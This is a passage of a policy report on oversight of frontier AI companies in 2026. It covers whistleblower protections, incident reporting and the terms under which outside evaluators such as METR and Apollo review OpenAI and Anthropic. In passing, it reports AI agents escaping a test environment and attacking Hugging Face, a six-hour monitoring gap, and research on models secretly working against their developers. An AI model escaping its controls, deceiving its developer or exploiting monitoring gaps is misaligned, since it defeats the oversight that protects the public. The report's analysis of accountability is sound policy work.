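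The schedule is also slow. OpenAI's responders let a test continue on 27 June 2026, and agents attacked Hugging Face two weeks later. If directors receive a summary every 91 days, the chance that one will arrive in a given fortnight is only about 15%. NASA's staff pick out urgent hazards as reports come in, and an AI company would need someone to do the same.

An employee who suffers retaliation can ask a court for damages and for an order to stop it. The California Legislature's *SB 53* also lets her recover her lawyers' fees if she wins. A lawsuit is a much greater threat to a company than the state's fine for retaliation, which is at most $10,000 per violation. A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in that amount every eleven minutes.

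### Incident reports and the first year

SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services. The deadline is 15 days, or 24 hours if the danger is imminent, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. Employees can report a company that misses the deadline.

California may not have required anyone to report the attack on Hugging Face, the best-known AI safety failure of 2026. Under the law, a loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it kills or injures someone, and no injuries are known. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but no published estimate puts the damage near the law's $1 billion threshold. A company must also report a model that deceives it to get around its controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke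 such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could disagree about whether the agents' message board meets that description.

The public can't yet tell whether employees are using California's SB 53 to make reports. The law exempts those reports from public-records requests, and the state won't publish its first anonymised summary of incidents until 2027. It isn't publicly known whether any employee's report contributed to the state's November lawsuit against OpenAI.

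Even a report that reaches the state may not lead to a correction. The Office of Emergency Services has no clear power to make a company change what it does, and the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when nobody has broken the law. The Institute for Law & AI adds that both need access to specialists who can judge the danger. Without them, state officials in Sacramento could neglect a warning that had made it through every layer of the company.

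### Dangers that no law forbids

Most American whistleblower laws protect people who report violations of the law. That works reasonably well for fraud, which has been illegal for centuries. But legislators usually forbid a dangerous practice after it has hurt someone, and a fault in a new AI model may be the first of its kind. If the company isn't breaking any law, an employee who reports the fault would risk her job without protection.

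Sayidali and colleagues apply this to the Hugging Face attack. They consider it unclear whether current law would have protected an OpenAI employee who had realised beforehand that an agent could escape its test environment and had told a government body. Federal law has long protected reports of a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, but only when government employees make them.

Unlike most states, New York has a labour law that protects private-sector workers, including contractors, who reasonably believe that their employer's conduct poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if the conduct is legal. Danger to one person can be enough. The state's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, will require large AI developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours. The act has no whistleblower protection of its own, so employees will depend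 on the labour law.

The European Union protects only people who report breaches, but its AI Act widens what counts as a breach. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have to assess and reduce serious risks, so a large gap in monitoring could violate the Act. Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has applied to people who report such violations. It also covers contractors and relatives who might suffer retaliation at work, such as a spouse who also works in AI. The directive protects people who go public if the authorities fail to act or the danger is imminent, whereas SB 53 doesn't explicitly protect public disclosure. European employees may still lack this protection if the Act doesn't apply to the model they report on, as may be true of models a company uses only internally.

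The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would extend New York's approach nationwide. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with bipartisan support. The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) record shows that it went to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions. The bill would protect people who report a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. According to Legisletter's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a worker could take a warning to Congress, the Justice Department or her boss, and a company that retaliated could have to reinstate her and give her double back pay.

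Descriptions of the bill differ on whether it covers contractors. The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) lists them as covered, while Sayidali and colleagues treat their inclusion as an improvement in a later version. Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed that version in June 2026 as an amendment to the annual defence bill.

Neither version had become law by the latest reports. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* describes organised support for the bill, including a letter from 22 groups. In late September Grassley tried to pass it by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. Republican senators stopped two AI safety bills from advancing this way that month, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The whistleblower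 bill was still pending on 5 November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that lawmakers were still trying to add chip export restrictions to the defence bill at the start of December, so it may still have been possible to add the whistleblower amendment too. If Congress passes neither version before its term ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to start again. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53 and has won a seat in the House, plans to pursue federal AI whistleblower protections there, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

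Congress could also weaken state laws. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that another bill, the FRONTIER Act, would put the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal control. By November one of its sponsors was rewriting it to override only state laws that are less strict. Whether SB 53's whistleblower rules would survive depends on the final wording.

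### What companies promise

A company can offer its staff more than the law requires. OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy, for example, is open to all employees, not only those SB 53 covers. In October 2024, Anthropic promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to provide an anonymous way to report breaches to the officer in charge of the policy, and a way to take complaints about that officer to the board. It also promised not to use non-disparagement clauses to stop people from raising safety concerns.

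Anthropic's promise directly addressed the risks that reports would go to someone with a conflict of interest and that contracts would restrict employees from raising concerns. But each company judges for itself whether it has kept its promise, unless an employee can persuade a court that the promise was binding.

No published rating shows which company's channel works best. The Future of Life Institute includes whistleblowing policies in its AI Safety Index, but the overall grades, such as Anthropic's C+, the highest in the summer 2025 edition, cover many other subjects. A good rating would need the number of reports at each company, the response times, the share of reports that led to a correction, and what had happened to the senders' careers a year later.

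### An employee who talks to an evaluator

Suppose the engineer with the six-hour monitoring gap describes it to an outside evaluator who is working at the company's office. A month later, the company dismisses her for mishandling confidential information. The evaluator knows more about AI monitoring than almost any official she could have told, but none of the four laws clearly protects that conversation:

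| Law | If she told only the evaluator | If she had also told her manager | If she had told the government instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and California labour law | No clear protection | Protects that report if it concerned a violation, or a catastrophic danger and she is a covered employee | The same conditions apply |
| EU directive and AI Act | No clear protection, unless the evaluator runs the company's reporting channel | Protects a report made through the company's channel if it concerned a breach of EU law | Protects it on the same condition |
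| New York labour law | No clear protection | Protects that report if it concerned a violation or a substantial and specific danger | Protects it, though she normally has to try her employer first |
| Federal bill, if Congress passes it | No clear protection | Would protect that report if it concerned a substantial and specific danger | Would protect it on the same condition |

California's SB 53 protects covered employees who report a problem to the attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over them, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct it. This list does not include outside evaluators. In 2024, the open letter "A Right to Warn" had called for a channel to boards, regulators and an independent organisation, but SB 53 did not include the independent organisation.

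If she had also told her manager, she could argue that the company really dismissed her for that protected report. She would have to show that she was reporting a kind of danger or violation the law covers, that she had reasonable cause to believe it existed, and that her report more likely than not contributed to her dismissal. It need not have been the only or main reason.

The company could still win by proving, with clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway for what she told the evaluator. Courts don't attach a number to that standard, but suppose it means 75% certainty. A judge who thinks there is a 65% chance that the company would have dismissed her anyway must then rule for her, but would rule for the company if it only had to show that this was more likely than not.

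The best evidence would be how the company treated other people who spoke to the evaluator. If ten engineers described unreleased systems to him and only the one who complained about monitoring lost her job, the company's explanation looks weak. Its contract with the evaluator matters too. A company that invites an outsider to interview its staff can hardly object when they answer his questions, though it can object if one of them also gives him secrets he didn't need. Korbak makes a similar argument about his own dismissal from OpenAI.

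An engineer in Paris who used the company's internal channel would have less to prove than an employee in New York. Once she shows that she made a protected report and then lost her job, a court applying the directive presumes that the dismissal was retaliation, and the company must prove it had justified grounds. The employee in New York would have to show that the company dismissed her because of her report.

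She could protect herself in any of these places by first reporting the gap through a protected channel and keeping a copy of her report. If she reported anonymously, it would be harder to prove that the company knew she had sent it. Legislators could fix this problem by adding evaluators with a duty of confidentiality to the list of protected recipients. A company could fix it without new legislation by appointing an outside organisation to run its internal channel, which the European directive allows.

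### Objections

AI companies have secrets worth protecting, and a disgruntled employee could call almost any disclosure a warning. San Francisco Public Press reports that some safety organisations, including a few that AI companies fund, want states to be careful because too much mandatory transparency could put leading developers at a competitive disadvantage. This concern is a better argument against publishing warnings than against reporting them confidentially to officials. Since 2016, federal law has given people immunity for revealing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, if their only purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity may therefore not help someone who warns of a danger that is still legal.

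Employees might also use these laws opportunistically. Someone who expects to lose her job for poor work could report a danger the week before and then claim retaliation. Courts would sometimes believe her, and a heavier burden of proof on the company makes that more likely. Suppose 100 dismissed employees sue, and 30 of them really suffered retaliation. The table shows how many mistakes courts might make under each rule, with invented numbers:

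| | Employee has to prove her whole case | Company has to prove it would have dismissed her anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Real retaliation that courts miss | 12 of 30 | 5 of 30 |
| Fair dismissals that courts punish | 4 of 70 | 12 of 70 |
| Total mistakes | 16 | 17 |

The totals are almost the same, so the choice depends on which mistake does more harm. A company that loses a case it should have won pays damages to one person, but if a company gets away with retaliation, other employees may be afraid to report faults that could hurt many people. The stricter rule for companies therefore seems right for serious dangers, though it would be harder to defend for complaints about office procedures. Legislators can also limit opportunism in other ways. The federal bill offers no financial reward for reporting, and the aviation programme gives no immunity for deliberate violations.

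The most likely drawback may be that companies write their safety frameworks defensively. A large developer in California breaks the law when it departs from its published framework, so it has a reason to promise less. A lawyer might change "we monitor all agents continuously" to "we monitor agents as appropriate", and the engineer with the six-hour gap would lose her easier route to protection. SB 53 specifies which subjects a framework must cover but mostly lets companies decide how strict it should be. Regulators could prevent this by setting minimum standards for a few important safeguards, such as monitoring, that companies could not avoid through vague wording.

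The annual notices could also become a formality, since an employee can acknowledge receiving one without trusting the reporting channel. A company could learn more by surveying its staff anonymously each year on whether they would use the channel. It could then send the results to the board.

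## Outside evaluators and control over what they publish

An embedded evaluator can look for dangers without waiting for an employee to report one. He can read test results and monitoring records, he knows enough to judge them, and he doesn't work for the manager whose release he might delay.

The evaluator still needs help from staff, because he can't read everything. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, who objected that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Random sampling answers part of his objection. Suppose a company has 10,000 records of its agents' work and 1% of them contain a serious problem. A sample of 300 records has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. But if a problem appears in only one record, the same sample has a 3% chance of including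 it. An engineer who has seen that record can tell the evaluator where to look.

Whether an outside evaluator can get a warning out of the company depends on four terms of his agreement. He must have access to the systems where the danger would appear, and he must be free to talk to staff, preferably without their managers present. It also matters how much control the company has over what he publishes, and whether he may tell readers that the company removed something.

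### The agreements of 2026

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI agreed within days that they should have "editorial independence". But both companies were still seeking strict control over publication as late as 5 October, according to two unnamed people cited in *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, a Reuters investigation carried by The Indian Express. The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. Anthropic replied that this account did not describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking to approve the full text of reports.

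OpenAI had already run a pilot that summer, in which METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine its monitoring system from 21 July to 11 August. They found several weaknesses and gave OpenAI a 61-page report, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The public got a summary on 22 October, ten weeks after the pilot ended. By then OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, though the evaluators had not checked the fixes. If the fixes work, the pilot led to a correction even though the public learned little from it.

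Anthropic announced the most generous agreement on 15 October. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees received company computers, office space and about the same internal access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Model design is off limits because evaluators may also work for other companies. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic says it generally tries to share even this when the stakes justify it, after an internal review.

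Anthropic's other evaluators have fewer rights. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Approval rights can mislead the public even if every published report is accurate. Suppose 100 assessments produce 30 unfavourable reports, and the companies block 20 of them. The public then sees 80 reports, of which 12.5% are unfavourable, although the true share is 30%.

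On 5 November, METR also published its separate assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. OpenAI's agreements with four organisations followed on 16 November. Apollo Research is studying whether models could secretly work against their developers, and METR is examining OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. ITPro reports that Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests, while Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. thezvi thought Goodfire's part looked much like contract work.

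| Arrangement | Access | Talking to staff | Control over publication | May the evaluator say that something was removed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood pilot at OpenAI | Internal code and documents, with an escort and on OpenAI's devices | Some technical staff | Broad summary only; OpenAI could redact sensitive information | Not independently |
| Anthropic's agreement with METR | Similar to Anthropic's risk assessors, except customer data, legal advice and model design | Staff may share information as they would with a colleague, within the same limits | No veto; redactions only in narrow categories set in advance | Yes, and whether the removal was justified |
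| METR's assessment of Anthropic | Internal data on training, computing power and unreleased models | Interviews with relevant staff | METR chose its conclusions; Anthropic could redact any non-public information | Yes, and whether findings depended on it |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Selected models, training data and monitoring systems | Approved staff; others only after Apollo involves OpenAI | OpenAI may request redaction of confidential information | Yes, and how it affects the conclusions |
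| METR at OpenAI | One training run, plus a planned second test of monitoring | Unclear | OpenAI redacts confidential information | OpenAI says evaluators can disclose major redactions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Approved models and safety documents | Approved researchers | Same as METR | Same as METR |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Unclear | Same as METR | Same as METR |

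Evaluators with more access are not always freer to disclose what was withheld. The researchers in the summer pilot saw OpenAI's code but could not independently disclose redactions, whereas Apollo has narrower access to staff but more freedom to explain what is missing.

Companies can also soften a report without removing its findings. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки*, OpenAI changed the structure, tone and emphasis of the outside investigators' report on the Hugging Face attack, although the investigators said their main conclusions stayed the same.

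### The evidence Anthropic removed

METR concluded in November that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, and that the company's use of AI probably explained most of the increase. This finding counts as a warning in this report because faster progress leaves less time to find and fix dangerous abilities before the next model arrives.

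The conclusion was made public, but Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR as saying that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR considered most useful. METR's text, which uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reproduces in German, includes a table of the important evidence METR could and could not discuss. METR acknowledged that the public would have to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal.

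Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that details of what was driving the speedup were commercially sensitive and could provide "a roadmap for others to go faster". The second reason is serious, since publishing the details could make the danger worse. But both reasons justify the same redactions, so outsiders can't tell which mattered more to Anthropic, which was about to sell shares.

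Anthropic probably did not dictate METR's conclusions. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR also criticised Anthropic's public risk report from August for understating the acceleration. A company with control over the findings would probably have removed that criticism. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its assessments, though AI companies give it access and free use of their models. It has an interest in being invited back, but it had criticised Anthropic before. In May, METR (2026) reviewed part of another Anthropic risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR had also seen confidential material for that review, including five passages missing from the public version, according to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

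Readers can't check whether METR correctly interpreted the evidence that Anthropic redacted. Much of it had several plausible interpretations, and METR's own researchers disagreed about some of them. Their view of what might slow Anthropic down changed several times as they received more details. An outside specialist with the same evidence might have reached a different conclusion.

A redaction also does not show that the missing evidence was damaging to the company. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a company has damaging evidence. A company with such evidence would redact something 90% of the time, and a company without it would do so 60% of the time to protect ordinary secrets. An evaluator who is free to criticise redactions would object to them in 80% of the cases where the company has damaging evidence and 5% of the others.

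| What the reader learns | Chance that the company is hiding damaging evidence |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because the evaluator may not mention redactions | 20% |
| The company redacted something, but the evaluator may not comment further | 27% |
| The evaluator objects to the redaction | 86% |
| The evaluator could have objected but did not | 7% |

Readers learn little from seeing only that a report was redacted. They learn much more if an evaluator they trust also gives an opinion of the redaction.

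In the November assessment, METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether its findings depended significantly on the missing information. The October agreement goes further by letting METR say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, according to a statement by Anthropic reported in Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). McCandlish said the assessment began before the embedded-evaluator programme and was separate from it, so the heavy redactions don't show how Anthropic will use its narrower redaction rights under the October agreement. Those rights may still cover a lot, because Anthropic considers details of training and computing power commercially sensitive.

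Even a heavily redacted report can help people hold a company to its promises. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, compared the report with Anthropic's safety policy and wrote that the company appeared to have crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration" (quoted by Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). Anthropic could dispute her conclusion, but it would have to explain why its own threshold did not apply.

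METR published its conclusion, so Anthropic did not suppress the warning itself. Anthropic's redactions of the evidence resemble filtering, because it gave a reason for them. METR could tell readers about the redactions, but that is not the same as appealing to someone who can reverse them. An independent referee with access to the full report could hear such an appeal without publishing any secrets.

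### What an employee can tell Apollo

Suppose the engineer who found the six-hour monitoring gap works at OpenAI and wants to tell Apollo's team about it. OpenAI has approved a list of employees for Apollo to talk to. If she isn't on the list and approaches the team anyway, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR story. She therefore can't use Apollo to report a danger without her employer's knowledge. OpenAI says evaluators can ask to speak to people not on the list, but they still need its permission.

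If she is on the list, she can explain the gap, but Apollo still needs a formal attestation from OpenAI or proof of its own before publishing what she said. This rule makes it easier for Apollo to report a technical fault than an attempt to hide one. Proof of a fault may be easy to get, since Apollo could ask to run an agent for seven hours, see whether the recording stops, and publish the result. If her manager had told her to delete her message about the gap, Apollo would have much more trouble confirming it.

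A good argument for requiring confirmation is that employees can misunderstand a system or repeat a rumour, and an evaluator that published their mistakes would damage the company and itself. The requirement's weakness is that OpenAI is one of only two possible sources of confirmation. Apollo may disclose a refusal, but if only a few people knew about the problem, asking for the attestation could reveal who had talked.

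OpenAI's announcement describes the staff available to Apollo as "researchers who can provide context". This suggests that OpenAI expects them to explain records and experiments, not to raise complaints.

The ban on redacting a finding simply because it is unfavourable prevents the most obvious abuse, but it is harder to enforce than it sounds. Under the terms Apollo announced, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence behind a conclusion, and the evidence for an unfavourable finding about an unreleased model will nearly always be confidential. A company could leave the finding in place but get the supporting evidence removed, making the finding less convincing. Apollo can respond by explaining how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them.

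OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes Apollo's terms, which allow this for "technical infeasibility, security risks, or IP protection". Apollo plans to list the questions it couldn't assess, so readers should at least know what the assessment leaves out.

### Sam Altman's pledge

On 12 September, Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match Anthropic's plan for embedded evaluators and give them "employee-like access". Many safety researchers thought the November agreements fell well short of that promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that the evaluators' access was very narrow, that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages.

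Tomek Korbak, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October, called Altman's statement "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. His dismissal gives him a reason to judge OpenAI harshly. Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI, was also critical. But OpenAI's own announcement supports part of the criticism. In a footnote, the company said METR's assessment would be "less expansive" than the one METR had proposed in October. METR had said in its proposal that evaluators would ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions.

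OpenAI's spokesperson Gaby Raila answered that embedded evaluations had no established standards and that the company expected to deepen these relationships over time. OpenAI also calls the agreements a first phase. thezvi was glad that OpenAI had chosen credible organisations without being forced to, but concluded that the programme did not meet Altman's commitment. He noticed that the announcement cited the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement between technology companies and President Trump, but not the September pledge.

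Judging by the published terms, the critics are right that OpenAI has not yet kept the pledge. An employee who assesses risks doesn't normally need approval to discuss her work with a colleague on another team. OpenAI could still keep the pledge in a later phase, and it has already given Apollo the right to discuss redactions, which the summer pilot did not include. Anthropic's agreement with METR comes closer to employee-level access, although it too excludes the models' design.

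### The bodies that could stop a release

An evaluator can publish a warning but can't order a company to act on it. At OpenAI and Anthropic, executives and directors have that power, and each company has a body that is supposed to keep them focused on safety.

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is part of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company, and that board appoints the committee's members. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that the committee could require safety measures, including halting a release that is within the company's own risk thresholds. Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, has a seat on the foundation's board but only observes meetings of the company's board.

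The committee therefore has the formal power to stop a dangerous release, but it isn't publicly known whether it has ever done so. Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press in November 2025 because the committee's proceedings are confidential. It also isn't publicly known what part, if any, the committee played in OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI could publish how many releases the committee reviewed, delayed and stopped each year, without revealing anything about the models.

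Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust exercises power less directly. Anthropic set it up in 2023 so that people with no financial stake in the company would choose some of its directors. The trustees choose their own successors, and the design let them elect a growing number of directors, up to a majority of the board. A large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

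The trust can't veto a model's release. Under the 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy decided whether to release a model with dangerous new abilities. They had to send their decision and the supporting reports to the board and the trust before going ahead. To stop the release, the trustees would have had to persuade the directors to intervene, or replace the ones they had elected, which could easily take longer than the release itself. The trust is not publicly known to have stopped a release.

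Both bodies rely heavily on what the company tells them, as OpenAI's old board did. Embedded evaluators could help if they sent these bodies unredacted reports without going through management. The directors already have a duty to protect the company's secrets, so the usual reason for redacting a public report would not apply to them.

### The comparison with bank examiners

Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners regulators station inside large banks, but admits the comparison is imperfect. Both work on the premises because a large institution knows more about its own risks than outsiders do. Krell's point about numbers counts against the comparison, since large banks have whole teams of resident examiners and METR has six people at Anthropic.

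The legal differences matter more. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises America's national banks, keeps examiners at the largest ones. Federal law lets them examine all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. The bank can't choose its examiners, limit which staff they talk to or send them away. If they find a dangerous practice, the regulator can order the bank to stop it, fine the bank or remove the executives responsible.

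AI companies choose their evaluators and negotiate what the evaluators may see. The evaluators can't force anyone to answer a question or fix a fault. RBC-Ukraine reports that more than 200 researchers have signed an open letter asking for fully independent reviews, broad access to models and protection for evaluators from company retaliation.

Bank examiners are less free to publish than AI evaluators, because federal rules keep their findings about individual banks confidential. They can accept this because the regulator can act on the findings without public support. AI evaluators have no regulator's power behind them, and a company that ignores them may change its mind only when customers, investors or politicians read their findings. Redactions therefore weaken AI evaluators much more than confidentiality weakens bank examiners.

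Legal powers help only if the regulator uses them. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved findings from its supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks had. The Federal Reserve's own review concluded that supervisors had seen serious weaknesses but had not done enough to make the bank fix them. The rules on prompt corrective action didn't force them to act, because the bank's reported capital stayed above the required level until shortly before it collapsed.
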